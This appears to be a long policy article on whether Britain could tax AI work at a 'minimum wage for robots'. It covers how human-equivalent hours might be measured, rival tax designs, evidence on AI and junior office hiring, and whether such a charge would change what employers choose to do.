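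People who already knew the job did it much faster. When METR gave outside contractors some real problems from its own code, they took between 5 and 18 times as long as the staff who maintained that code. One bug took a member of staff 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and both solutions received full marks. At the National Living Wage, the same repair comes to £1.06 or £17.16. The right figure depends on whether the firm would otherwise have used its own experienced employee or someone new to the code.

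Some of METR's choices make sense for testing AI but not for calculating wages. It left out failed attempts, partly because its payment scheme had encouraged people to give up early and move on to other tasks. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. An employer also pays for time spent on failed attempts, so a tax meant to match wages would have to count it. Very short tasks are a problem too, because in a sample of recordings, people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

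Measured times are scarcest for long tasks like Radclyffe's. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examined a later version of METR's collection, in which only five of the 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more had measured lengths. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Asking firms to keep timesheets may not help much. *Efficiency vs Capability* set aside a METR study of 57 software developers because the developers had been selective about which tasks they submitted and unreliable in reporting their time. METR had acknowledged both problems, which arose even though the developers' reports did not affect any tax bill.

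An official also can't work out the human time from how hard the AI found the task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks that take a human 30 minutes were hardly any harder for AI than tasks that take about 2 minutes. A charge by the human hour would rise fifteenfold over the same range.

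All this concerns software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as "cleaner" than real paid work, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and producing results that a program cannot score. Office work also involves waiting. Someone completing a supplier questionnaire may need a figure from the finance department and spend two days on other things until it arrives. If Radclyffe's two weeks include such delays, 75 hours and £953 are both too high.

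### Hard cases

Office workers were writing spreadsheet macros, short programs that repeat a series of steps, decades before ChatGPT. A good macro could copy 75 hours' worth of figures in seconds without AI. If the law counted every human-equivalent hour that software saved, a firm using the macro would owe the full £953. If the law exempted ordinary software, the firm could ask an AI model to write the macro, pay the charge on a few hours of programming and then run it every month untaxed. A tax on tokens or AI spending would have the same loophole.

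EA Global AI's customers still have to check the drafts that its software writes. If checking takes 7.5 hours on a 75-hour job, the AI has saved 67.5 hours, and the charge should be £858. To claim the reduction, the firm would need a record of the checking time, which it would have an incentive to exaggerate. An hour of checking may also cost more than an hour of typing. A reviewer on £40 an hour costs as much for one hour as three hours at the National Living Wage. Srivastava, Swami and Swami, three consultants in health economics, complain in *DELIVERED IN AN HOUR, BUT AT WHAT COST?* that most claims about time saved in their field count the junior analyst's hours but omit the extra time that senior reviewers spend.

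AI also does a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do. A shop might use it to read 10,000 customer comments that it used to archive unread. A person taking three minutes over each would need 500 hours, so a wage-sized tax would come to £6,355. No clerk would have lost any work, and the shop would probably leave the comments unread rather than pay that much. A replacement tax would be just as hard to justify, because there was never a wage for the Treasury to tax.

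An agent that saves fifty people 45 minutes each a week saves 37.5 hours in total, the equivalent of a full-time employee. A charge by the human-equivalent hour would be £477 a week. A tax on jobs removed would be nothing as long as the firm kept all fifty people, as Rototherm seems to be trying to do. Conger told Thomas that productivity there had risen by more than 20% in two years and that the aim was to change people's roles, not to replace them. Under a flat tax per robot, the firm would say it had one agent, and officials would have to decide whether to count it as one or fifty.

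Tasks that the AI gets wrong also complicate the count. If an employee notices the error and redoes the whole job by hand, the AI has used machine time and tokens but displaced nobody. If no one notices, the AI has still displaced the clerk's work, and the firm has a bad spreadsheet. The obvious remedy is a refund for failed work, but it would reward firms for reporting failures. METR defines the limit of what a model can do as the point where it fails half the time, so failures would not be rare.

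### What counts as a robot in law

A law would also have to define what it was taxing. When Mitha considered this in 2017, there was no agreed definition of a robot, and the European Parliament had just voted against creating one. The proposal before Parliament described robots as "physical machines, equipped with sensors", which would cover an internet-connected vacuum cleaner but not Radclyffe's software. Mitha preferred a "form neutral" definition that included bots and other autonomous AI, and that ministers could extend as technology changed. A definition that wide risks covering everything. Mitha quoted David Poole's remark that most robots are software and no different, really, from a spreadsheet.

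Xavier Oberson, a professor of tax law at the University of Geneva, proposed taxing an imaginary salary. As Transformer's *Why we need to think about taxing AI* explains, he took the idea from a Swiss tax on homeowners. They pay tax on the rent that their home could have earned, so that the system treats owners and tenants more equally. In the same way, a firm would pay tax on roughly the salary it would have paid a person to do the robot's work. The comparison with housing has a weakness, though. Swiss officials can see what similar homes rent for, because plenty of people still rent. The more completely AI takes over an occupation, the fewer human salaries there are to compare with. (Swiss voters decided in 2025 to abolish the tax on homes.)

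Mitha's version of imputed income would start from the wages of the workers the robot replaced and rise each year with earnings or inflation. He admitted that firms can rarely link a particular robot to particular lost jobs.

Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, would go further and make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. In *Navigating the future of work*, Ahn (2024) proposes applying the tax to systems that can make autonomous decisions. He accepts that governments can tax equipment without making it a person, but thinks personhood would give the tax a clearer basis. He argues partly from the mistaken claim that economics has so far regarded only human labour as creating value. Most economists abandoned that idea in the nineteenth century, and governments have long taxed income from capital.

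Personhood would not settle the amount either, because the firm that owned an AI "person" would decide how much to pay it, and could merge a thousand agents into one or do the reverse. Still, the idea may not be far-fetched. Reuven Avi-Yonah, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told Transformer that he expects many technology companies to put autonomous systems inside shell companies anyway, to limit their own liability.

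The experts Transformer interviewed disagreed about whether a workable line exists. The economist Spencer Bastani said it is hard to tell a machine that replaces workers from one that makes them more productive. Bret Bogenschneider thought the line might become easier to draw as autonomous agents take over from machines that only follow instructions. Bastani's argument is stronger, at least for a tax meant to protect jobs, because a machine's autonomy does not determine whether it replaces workers. A macro with no autonomy can replace a clerk, while a highly autonomous agent that looks for fraud overnight may replace nobody.

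#### Varoufakis and the harvester

Yanis Varoufakis, the economist and former Greek finance minister, thinks the whole distinction is hopeless. His example, in the World Economic Forum's *Taxing robots won't work, says Yanis Varoufakis*, is a farmer called Luke who employs Ken to drive a harvester and then replaces him with a robot called Nexus. Since Nexus earns nothing, the state would have to tax Luke as if he were still paying Ken's last salary. Varoufakis sees three problems with this:

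- Ken's pay would have changed over the years, so Luke and the tax office would argue about what he would be earning now.
- Some new machines will never have had a human operator, so there is no salary to copy.
- The harvester displaced far more workers than Nexus did, and nobody asks Luke to pay income tax on the harvester.

A tax on the sale of robots would avoid the arguments about Ken's salary. But Radclyffe expects that manufacturers would respond by building Nexus into the harvester, so that nobody could tax the robot separately.

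Radclyffe's minimum wage for robots avoids the salary problems better than Gates's original proposal did. The government sets a new minimum wage every year, and the rate would be £12.71 regardless of what Ken used to earn, or whether the AI had replaced a worker at all. Someone would still have to estimate Ken's hours.

The comparison with the harvester is harder to answer. Varoufakis says that only greater autonomy could justify treating Nexus differently, and that a machine is truly autonomous only if it is conscious. But a tax doesn't need such a deep distinction. British law charges VAT on chocolate-covered biscuits but not on chocolate-covered cakes, without relying on a theory of what a cake is. A government could also say that Ken needs help now, whereas the farm workers whom the harvester displaced are long gone. But then it would be taxing machines for being new, and would have to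 decide when each of them stopped being new.

His point about bundling is the most damaging in practice, and it applies even more to software. A company can sell an accounting package that includes an AI agent for a single price, and neither the customer nor HMRC can tell from the invoice how much of that price is for the agent.

### Taxing something that companies already meter

Nicole Kobie objected in TechFinitive that firms would report whatever lowered their tax bill. She also doubted that governments could manage a complicated new calculation when they struggle with corporation tax. Her example was Starbucks, which legally paid no corporation tax the previous year after paying royalties and licence fees to itself.

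The damage from misreporting depends on the unit being taxed. A tax authority can detect misreporting most easily when it can compare a firm's figures with someone else's. It can't do this for human-equivalent hours, because nobody actually works them. When a firm spends money on AI, the seller also records the sale, so a buyer who hides the spending risks a mismatch. That check is weaker when both companies belong to the same group, as in the Starbucks case, or when they agree to call the purchase something else.

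A tax could avoid measuring AI's work altogether. Mitha discussed William Meisel's suggestion of a "payroll tax on computers" that would rise with a company's turnover per employee, which can be calculated from existing company records. But a fuel wholesaler may have a huge turnover and few staff for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mitha warned that a large company could buy a low-wage business to reduce its average turnover per employee.

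The best reply to Kobie is to tax something that companies already measure. AI companies count tokens to bill their customers, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for a surcharge on the use of AI models at the point of sale. A company that billed by the token and under-reported its sales to HMRC would have to undercharge its customers or keep two sets of books. The tax would still have gaps, because different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens, a firm can run a freely available model on its own computers without buying tokens, and some work might move abroad.

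The larger problem with metering tokens is that the count doesn't show whether AI has replaced a worker. A teenager revising for an exam, a charity translating letters and a firm that has just replaced its data entry clerk would all pay the same rate. The 20 seconds of data entry could easily use fewer tokens than an afternoon of homework help. A government would have to keep the rate low to spare the teenager and the charity. If the AI for Radclyffe's data entry task cost £100, a 10% tax on AI spending would raise £10, about a twenty-fifth of the £246 lost in income tax and National Insurance. A higher rate for uses that displace workers would raise more, but officials would then have to work out which uses those were.

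## Whether AI is replacing office workers

A tax on AI can protect jobs only if AI is displacing workers in the first place. Radclyffe believes it is, but his phrase "a job from the economy gone" covers several events, each of which needs different evidence. Suppose an office employs ten clerks to answer supplier questionnaires:

| Event | In the office of ten | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
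| Software takes over a task | AI drafts the answers and the ten clerks check them | Surveys of how firms use AI |
| The firm cuts a job | The manager dismisses one clerk | Redundancy figures and layoff announcements |
| A vacancy never opens | A clerk retires and the manager does not advertise the post | Job adverts and payrolls |
| Someone is out of work for good | A school-leaver who would have got the post never finds steady work | Records that follow the same people for many years |

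Automating a task may not reduce employment. Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained why in an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. If automation halves the time a piece of work takes, competition may halve its price. If customers then buy more than twice as much of it, the industry needs more workers than before. Car makers employed more people after adopting the assembly line because far more households could afford a car. Klein Teeselink said economists know little about which jobs would follow this pattern. Answering supplier questionnaires probably wouldn't, since a supplier fills in only the ones that customers send. Writing bids might, because a firm that spends less on each bid may bid more often.

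If Radclyffe is right that firms are hiring less without making widespread cuts, the effect should appear in job adverts and payrolls before it appears in redundancies.

### What British employers report

In June 2026, about 35% of British businesses with ten or more employees told the Office for National Statistics (ONS) that they used AI, up from about 12% in late 2023. Only 10% of the businesses using AI described their use as extensive, and 15% said that more than half their staff used it in their daily work. Just 2% of businesses used robotics, so any tax would fall mainly on software.

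The survey found few job losses. Around half of businesses said AI had not changed their headcount, and many of the others were unsure or said the question did not apply. Medium-sized firms were the most likely to report a cut, at just under 7%. Among firms that used AI to improve their operations, which is how EA Global AI's customers use it, 6% had reduced headcount, 1% had increased it and 63% had seen no change.

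These are percentages of firms, so a company that cut one job counts the same as one that cut 500. The question also misses some of the lost hiring that worries Radclyffe. A firm that had planned to grow from 50 people to 55, but stayed at 50 because of AI, could truthfully report no change.

The Decision Maker Panel, the Bank of England's regular survey of companies, similarly found that AI had made no material difference to the number of employees at most firms over the previous three years. The ONS cites this finding, which was published in January 2026. *Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), an analysis on the Bank's staff blog, reports that firms expected only a minor reduction in employee numbers in the coming years.

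The British Chambers of Commerce surveyed smaller businesses early in 2026. Of those using AI, 95% said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year, and 86% of firms said job roles had not changed, according to *Major jump in tech adoption*, from ISER, a research institute at the University of Essex. But the type of AI made a large difference. *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, an analysis of the same survey by Bharier, Etheridge and Morais, found that most users relied on general tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. About one firm in ten had commissioned AI for its own processes, and around a fifth of those firms reported staff reductions because of it.

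A fifth of a tenth is 2% of all firms, or nearly 4% of the 54% that use AI. Firms with bespoke systems could therefore account for most of the 5% of AI-using firms that reported any effect. This suggests that the averages are low partly because most firms have done little more than give their staff a chatbot, and that cuts may become more common as bespoke systems spread. The firms that commissioned such systems may also have been planning to cut staff already.

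### Job adverts in exposed occupations

Most of the research on hiring compares jobs by their "exposure" to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Exposure does not measure whether any particular employer uses AI.

Egan grouped British occupations into fifths by exposure to AI and counted new online job adverts. In the most exposed fifth, adverts had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice the fall in the least exposed fifth. AI probably doesn't explain the whole 40%, because adverts for the least exposed jobs fell too, and AI is unlikely to have caused that. Mid-2022 was also close to the peak of an unusual hiring boom, so any fall measured from then looks large. Egan described the pattern as a correlation and warned that the exposed occupations might suffer more when the economy slows.

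*Canaries in the column?* (Schlicht, 2026), a second analysis on the Bank's blog, combined several measures of exposure to AI and checked the result against firms' own reports of using it. Between 2023 and early 2026, job adverts fell by 15% in the most exposed third of occupations, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service fell by 23% and for administration by 22%. Across 26 occupational groups, the rank correlation between exposure and growth in adverts was −0.70, where −1 would mean that adverts always did worse in the more exposed group. The pattern disappeared when Schlicht compared whole industries. She attributes this to the mix of jobs within an industry. Professional services, for example, includes both accountants, whose work is highly exposed, and building services staff, whose work is not.

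Exposed and unexposed jobs already had different hiring patterns before generative AI. In *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?*, Henseke and colleagues (2025) tried to allow for this. They built an exposure index from British surveys of what people do at work, estimated how exposure and hiring were related before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and projected that relationship forward. In the second quarter of 2025, vacancies in exposed occupations were about 5.5% below the projection. This gap is much smaller than the raw falls, and is probably a better guide to what AI could have caused.

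#### The King's College London study

Klein Teeselink's study used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, according to PoliticsHome. He scored each occupation's exposure to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could do in half the time a person takes, then averaged the scores of each firm's workers to score the firm. He told Singh that more and less exposed firms had moved in parallel before ChatGPT and gradually diverged afterwards.

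Highly exposed firms reduced total employment by 4.5% on average. Almost all of the fall was in junior posts, which declined by 5.8%. Egan adds that these firms were 16 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. A firm of 200 people could easily lose nine posts, or 4.5%, through resignations and retirements without dismissing anyone.

In the study, the effect appeared mainly in high-wage industries and occupations, which complicates Radclyffe's case for a "minimum wage for robots". In low-wage ones, exposed and less exposed firms behaved much alike even after ChatGPT's release. This pattern is also hard to reconcile with Schlicht's figures, in which some of the largest falls were in customer service and administration, where pay is often modest.

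Klein Teeselink does not claim to have found automation. He thinks his results "could all just reflect uncertainty". Managers who don't know whether they will need a junior analyst in three years may put off hiring one, even if they have automated nothing. A charge on AI work would then raise nothing from their firms, because no AI is doing the analyst's work. Talk of a future tax might reassure these managers or make them more uncertain.

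In a larger study, Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey examined hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. Postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many exposed tasks, such as basic administration and data entry, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). The researchers also found that the effect on pay depends on which tasks AI can do. Pay tends to fall when AI takes over the difficult part of a job, because more people can do what remains, and to rise when AI takes over the easy part, because the remaining work is harder. Software that drafts questionnaire answers for experts to approve mostly takes over the easy part. The experts may benefit, but trainees lose the routine work through which people used to become experts.

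#### London and the rest of the country

Radclyffe expected AI to have little effect on office jobs in London. But in June, Koopman (2026) reported in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'* that hiring had fallen faster in London than in any other major British city. LinkedIn's UK head told her that AI was not the main cause. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI to employers. Bharier and colleagues found that smaller firms far from London and the south-east were less likely to have adopted AI.

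If AI were reducing hiring in finance and technology, one would expect London to lead the decline, but high interest rates could produce the same pattern. It also doesn't show that jobs in Cardiff are safe, because Welsh firms that adopt AI later may cut hiring later. A clerk who loses a job in Wales probably has fewer other employers nearby than one in London.

### National Insurance, wages and weak demand

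British employers had several other reasons to hire less. In April 2025 the government raised employers' National Insurance from 13.8% of earnings above £9,100 a year to 15% of earnings above £5,000. The change adds about £803 a year to the cost of employing a full-time worker on the current National Living Wage. That wage rose from £11.44 an hour in April 2024 to £12.71 in April 2026, which adds almost £2,500 a year to full-time pay.

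Some firms in the Decision Maker Panel reported that they had reduced employment because of the National Living Wage, and a larger share had done so because of the National Insurance rise. At firms that had not cut staff in response to the National Insurance rise, employment was still growing by around 2.1%. Comparing them with firms that did cut staff may overstate the tax's effect, because growing firms have less reason to cut staff over a tax rise, and struggling firms may blame the tax for cuts they would have made anyway.

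UK vacancies peaked in 2022 and had been falling for nearly three years when National Insurance went up in April 2025. The increase could not have started the fall, but it could have deepened it, perhaps from as early as October 2024, when employers learned of it in the Budget.

AI may not be the main reason for the recent fall in UK job vacancies. Vacancies fell to 690,000 in August to October 2026, the lowest since 2014 outside the pandemic, and the decline was mostly in smaller businesses, according to EconoTimes' *UK Job Vacancies Fall to 690,000 as Small Firms Pull Back* (2026). Smaller businesses are also the least likely to use AI. In the ONS survey, 28% of firms with fewer than ten employees used it, compared with 49% of those with 250 or more. If AI were the main reason, one would expect large firms to lead the decline.

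Unemployment has also fallen, which does not fit a simple account of AI job losses. The rate was 5.1% in late 2025, when Insurance Journal's *AI Threatens to Displace Workers, Bank of England's Bailey Warns* (2025) reported that the Bank's governor expected AI to displace people, and 4.6% a year later. However, the official rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so it can fall without anyone finding a job. Pound Sterling Live noted in spring 2026 that commentators were pointing to rising inactivity.

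#### How far the studies can separate the causes

Comparing jobs that are more and less exposed to AI removes much of the effect of a payroll tax, because all employers pay it. But the 2025 rise was proportionally larger for low-paid workers, adding employer costs of about 3.2% of pay at the National Living Wage and about 2.2% at a salary of £50,000. The minimum wage affects low-paid work even more. These costs therefore can't easily explain why Klein Teeselink found the gap in high-wage firms, but they could explain part of the fall in adverts for administrators and customer service staff.

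Other causes are harder to rule out because they most affected the occupations exposed to AI. Schlicht points out that finance, information technology and professional services are highly exposed to AI and also changed most when people began working from home. Remote work makes it more expensive to train new graduates, so it could reduce junior hiring even without AI. Many of the same firms had also overhired during the pandemic. A study whose comparison period starts in 2021 begins in the middle of that boom, so any parallel trend it finds before ChatGPT covers less than two years. Schlicht concludes that confident attribution to AI "remains premature".

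### Young workers in American payroll data

The best-known American study uses records from the payroll company ADP. Its latest version, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI with workers of the same age in the other three fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other group. In July 2025, the gap was 15%.

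Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists did not find widespread displacement of workers. The gap among young people came mainly from reduced hiring, with little sign that more of them were leaving or losing their jobs. It was largest in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

The researchers tested several other explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for exposure to higher interest rates and remote work. It also went on widening well after interest rates had peaked. These are good reasons to suspect AI, but the same researchers list several weaknesses:

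- The gap shrinks when they account for education.
- Some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.
- The gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.
- Estimates that allow for a firm's overall hiring change with the details of the method.

The main dispute is over when the decline began. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), notes that AI models could do very little in 2022. Two papers found that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the US central bank started raising interest rates in March 2022, but before ChatGPT existed. One of them, by Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, also found that adverts for junior and senior roles in these occupations had fallen roughly in parallel since that spring, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). If AI were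 replacing mainly juniors, adverts for junior roles should have fallen further.

Another study covered by the same paper supports Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment within firms that had adopted AI, mostly because those firms hired fewer juniors. Comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes the effect of anything that affects all its staff equally, such as weak sales.

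SIEPR reports that when Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for the rival causes, the decline among young workers did not become notable until 2024. Interest rates and over-hiring could have caused the early part of the decline, and AI some of the later part, which may resolve the dispute about timing. Studies that count from 2022 would then overstate AI's effect.

More recent monthly figures show that employment in exposed jobs overall has slowed but not collapsed. In July 2026, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% growth in the least exposed, according to Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard*.

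### Layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). American employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, so companies attribute around 0.3% of layoffs to AI.

The count could be too high because companies have a reason to blame AI for layoffs. Investors might rather hear about new technology than about weak sales or past over-hiring. SIEPR found that some of these layoffs seemed to come from a wish to free up cash for AI investment, rather than from AI doing the workers' jobs. The count could also be too low because it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. Using its own model, Goldman estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June, more than twice the monthly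 average of announced cuts.

The number of announced layoffs attributed to AI also varies widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 such job cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The drop doesn't reflect a decline in what AI can do. A few large employers can dominate one month's total, and the reasons companies tend to give for layoffs probably change too. A tax on announced AI layoffs would have raised very little in October.

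*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an attempt by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US to estimate white-collar job losses that employers had not announced. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend in white-collar employment and compared it with actual employment. The trend would have produced about 33.4 million jobs, but there were about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

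This matches what Radclyffe says he sees in Britain. It is a weak measure of AI's effect because it has no comparison group and relies on the assumption that white-collar employment would have kept growing at its old pace through a pandemic, a hiring boom and a sharp rise in interest rates. The researchers themselves name over-hiring and interest rates as possible causes. Their figures on junior jobs are more informative. In the year to June 2026, the share of adverts for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries where AI use is widespread, but it hardly changed across the broader economy.

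### Studies that find little or no effect

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's research in Denmark is the best-known evidence against a large effect. They matched data on workers' use of AI with records of their employment and their firms. According to SIEPR's summary, AI changed which tasks people did and how they spent their time, but it had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings.

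Newer work has qualified this finding without overturning it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no general displacement and no gap among experienced workers, but they did find a fall in hiring among people in their early twenties. Research that starts from workers who already use AI in a job can easily miss people who never got one. Denmark's labour market also differs from Britain's, so finding no effect there would not rule out an effect in Britain.

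Several American findings agree with the Danish one. SIEPR reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points for workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points for those in the least exposed fifth. Federal Reserve economists found no evidence that adopting AI had reduced firms' job postings. Firms that bought business AI services through the expense company Ramp increased employment by 10% in the following two years, and the heaviest spenders accounted for the growth. Ramp's customers are disproportionately technology firms, and an expanding company can afford both more software and more staff, so the 10% does not show that AI creates jobs, though it does make it hard to argue that each purchase of AI removes one.

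The results depend partly on what the researchers measure. Many studies that find falling employment compare exposed occupations or firms with less exposed ones, whether or not the employer uses AI. Many that find no fall compare employers or workers who use AI with those who don't. One explanation for the difference is that exposed occupations are declining for other reasons. Another is Klein Teeselink's suggestion that firms stop hiring before they automate. A third is that firms that adopt AI are healthier, and their growth hides the jobs that AI replaced. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior hiring fell inside adopting firms, which favours the third explanation.

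AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some British office occupations since about 2024. Careful British estimates put the shortfall in jobs or firms exposed to AI at around 5%, and some of that may be due to other causes. The shortfall could grow quickly, because business use of AI in Britain has almost tripled in under three years and the American gap among young workers is still widening.

### Out of work "for the rest of their lives"

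None of these studies can test Radclyffe's most serious warning. ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody has been out of work because of generative AI for longer than that. The research also mostly counts jobs, and a fall in jobs doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost their income. In the ADP data, part of the 19% gap comes from growth in young people's employment in less exposed occupations. Some people who would once have become junior programmers or call-centre staff may be working in those occupations instead, perhaps for less money.

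The short-term evidence from America is mixed. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the four-week average of new claims for unemployment benefit was the lowest on record in November 2026. Recent graduates are doing worse. SIEPR puts their unemployment rate at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 percentage points in three years. Lichtenberg (2026) also reports, in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, that Goldman found workers displaced from AI-exposed jobs were taking about five weeks longer to find another, and that people aged 35 and over suffered most. Five extra weeks without work can badly damage a household's finances, but it is far less serious than permanent unemployment.

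Goldman expects the larger losses to come later. Joseph Briggs, one of its economists, estimated that the transition to AI could displace up to 9% of American workers, and argued that most of the harm from automation occurs in recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover between them. A firm that only left posts empty in good years may dismiss workers when sales fall, then find it can manage without them.

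If that happened in Britain, the present figures would be a poor guide to the danger. In the American case, the jobs did not return. Some clerks found other work, some retired early and some never worked steadily again, but the history does not show how many did each. To find out how many British workers fall into each group, researchers would have to follow individuals for years through tax and benefit records. Even those records would reveal little about a school-leaver who never got a first job, because there would be no earlier wage to compare with.

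## Whether a charge would slow the use of AI

A charge slows the use of AI only if it changes what employers decide to do. An employer who looks only at cost will use AI for a piece of work when

*price of the AI + charge + cost of switching < cost of the worker*

with each amount worked out per human-equivalent hour. The cost of switching covers setting up the software, checking its output and correcting its mistakes.

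### The employer's sum

A worker on the National Living Wage costs £14.23 an hour, made up of £12.71 in pay and £1.52 in employer's National Insurance. If AI can do an hour of the same work for a few pence and the state adds a wage-sized tax of £12.71, AI is still almost £1.50 cheaper. The gap is a little wider if the worker's cost includes the minimum pension contribution and is spread over only the hours left after statutory holidays, which brings it to just over £16. Raising the National Living Wage doesn't close the gap, because the tax and the worker's pay go up together. From April 2027 the tax would be £13.21 and the worker would cost £14.81.

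For better-paid staff the gap is much wider. The table shows the most that AI and switching can cost together, per human-equivalent hour, before the employer does better to keep the worker:

| Worker's hourly pay | Cost to the employer | Limit with a £3.28 replacement tax | Limit with a £12.71 wage-sized tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10.85 (aged 18 to 20) | £10.85 | £7.57 | Below zero |
| £12.71 | £14.23 | £10.95 | £1.52 |
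| £20 | £22.62 | £19.34 | £9.91 |
| £30 | £34.12 | £30.84 | £21.41 |

A tax protects a job only if using AI costs more than the new limit and less than the worker. The replacement tax would protect a minimum-wage clerk only if AI and switching together cost at least £10.95 an hour, which is unlikely for routine form-filling. The wage-sized tax would protect the same clerk if the two cost more than £1.52 an hour. At the £100 price assumed earlier, Radclyffe's data entry task costs £1.33 per human-equivalent hour, which is 19 pence below that limit, so the employer would still switch.

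Because the costs are so close, details of the law could decide whether AI or the clerk gets the work. Suppose a clerk has to spend 7.5 hours checking the result of the 75-hour task, at a cost of £107. If the law charges only for the 67.5 hours saved, using AI costs £1,065 in total and using the clerk costs £1,067. If it charges for all 75 hours, using AI costs £1,160 and the clerk keeps the work. The expense of checking is realistic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models in November on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

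If a worker earns £20 an hour, the employer would still save money by using AI and having its work checked. Even if the law charged for all 75 hours, AI with checking would cost £1,223, compared with £1,696 for the worker. Protecting someone on £30 an hour from AI that costs £1.33 an hour would take a charge of almost £33 an hour, more than two and a half times the minimum wage. Many of the white-collar workers in Cardiff whom Radclyffe is worried about earn too much for his minimum wage to protect them.

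The tax would best protect the youngest and lowest-paid workers. The Low Pay Commission's *The National Minimum Wage in 2026* lists a minimum of £10.85 an hour for people aged 18 to 20 and £8 for apprentices. A £12.71 tax would make even free software more expensive than either. Free software would also cost as much as a minimum-wage clerk at a very small firm that owes no employer's National Insurance. This would help some school-leavers, but most graduates looking for a first office job are over 20 and therefore too old for the £10.85 rate.

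#### Large firms, small firms and late charges

Set-up costs matter more to small firms because they have fewer hours of work to spread them over. Suppose it costs £5,000 to install the software and connect it to a company's files, and the company expects to use it for five years. A small firm where one clerk spends a tenth of the week on questionnaires would save 975 hours in that time, so set-up would add £5.13 to the cost of each hour saved. A large company with ten clerks doing this work full-time would save 97,500 hours, so even if set-up cost £15,000, it would add only 15 pence an hour.

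Both firms would switch to AI without a tax, but only the large company would switch with a wage-sized tax. Radclyffe told Thomas that a big company might have "a department of people" to deal with these requests. A charge would be least likely to save those jobs, because a large department can spread the cost of installation over many jobs.

Once a firm has switched to AI, it has already paid for the installation, and going back would mean recruiting and training new clerks. A charge that would have stopped the firm from adopting AI may therefore be too small to make it give AI up. This is a problem if ministers keep the "lever" at zero until they see serious job losses, because by then many of the firms they want to influence will have switched.

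#### AI that costs more than pennies

Some AI is expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on a set of demanding benchmarks. Even counting each dollar as a pound, that is cheaper than a worker on £30 an hour if the task would take the worker more than 53 minutes. A wage-sized tax would raise the break-even point to about an hour and a quarter, so for this kind of work it would protect workers only on tasks shorter than that.

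An employer would rarely choose a model as expensive as Fable 5.2 for data entry. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that its price is already too high to justify for many tasks. Buyers can use a cheaper model for routine work, so the price of the best model is a poor guide to the cost of replacing a clerk.

### Sales at a minimum-wage price

Radclyffe's own company is a small test of what customers will pay. He says it charges them the minimum wage for each human-equivalent hour, and Thomas reported that his AI business "has boomed". At £12.71 an hour, a customer saves about 11% compared with a minimum-wage clerk and 44% compared with someone on £20 an hour, before the cost of switching. Many companies would plausibly accept that.

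The customers could also have bought cheaper AI elsewhere. A legal minimum price would remove that option, so those who already choose to pay £12.71 would presumably keep paying it. To that extent, the firm's success suggests that a minimum price at this level would not stop companies from using AI for this kind of work.

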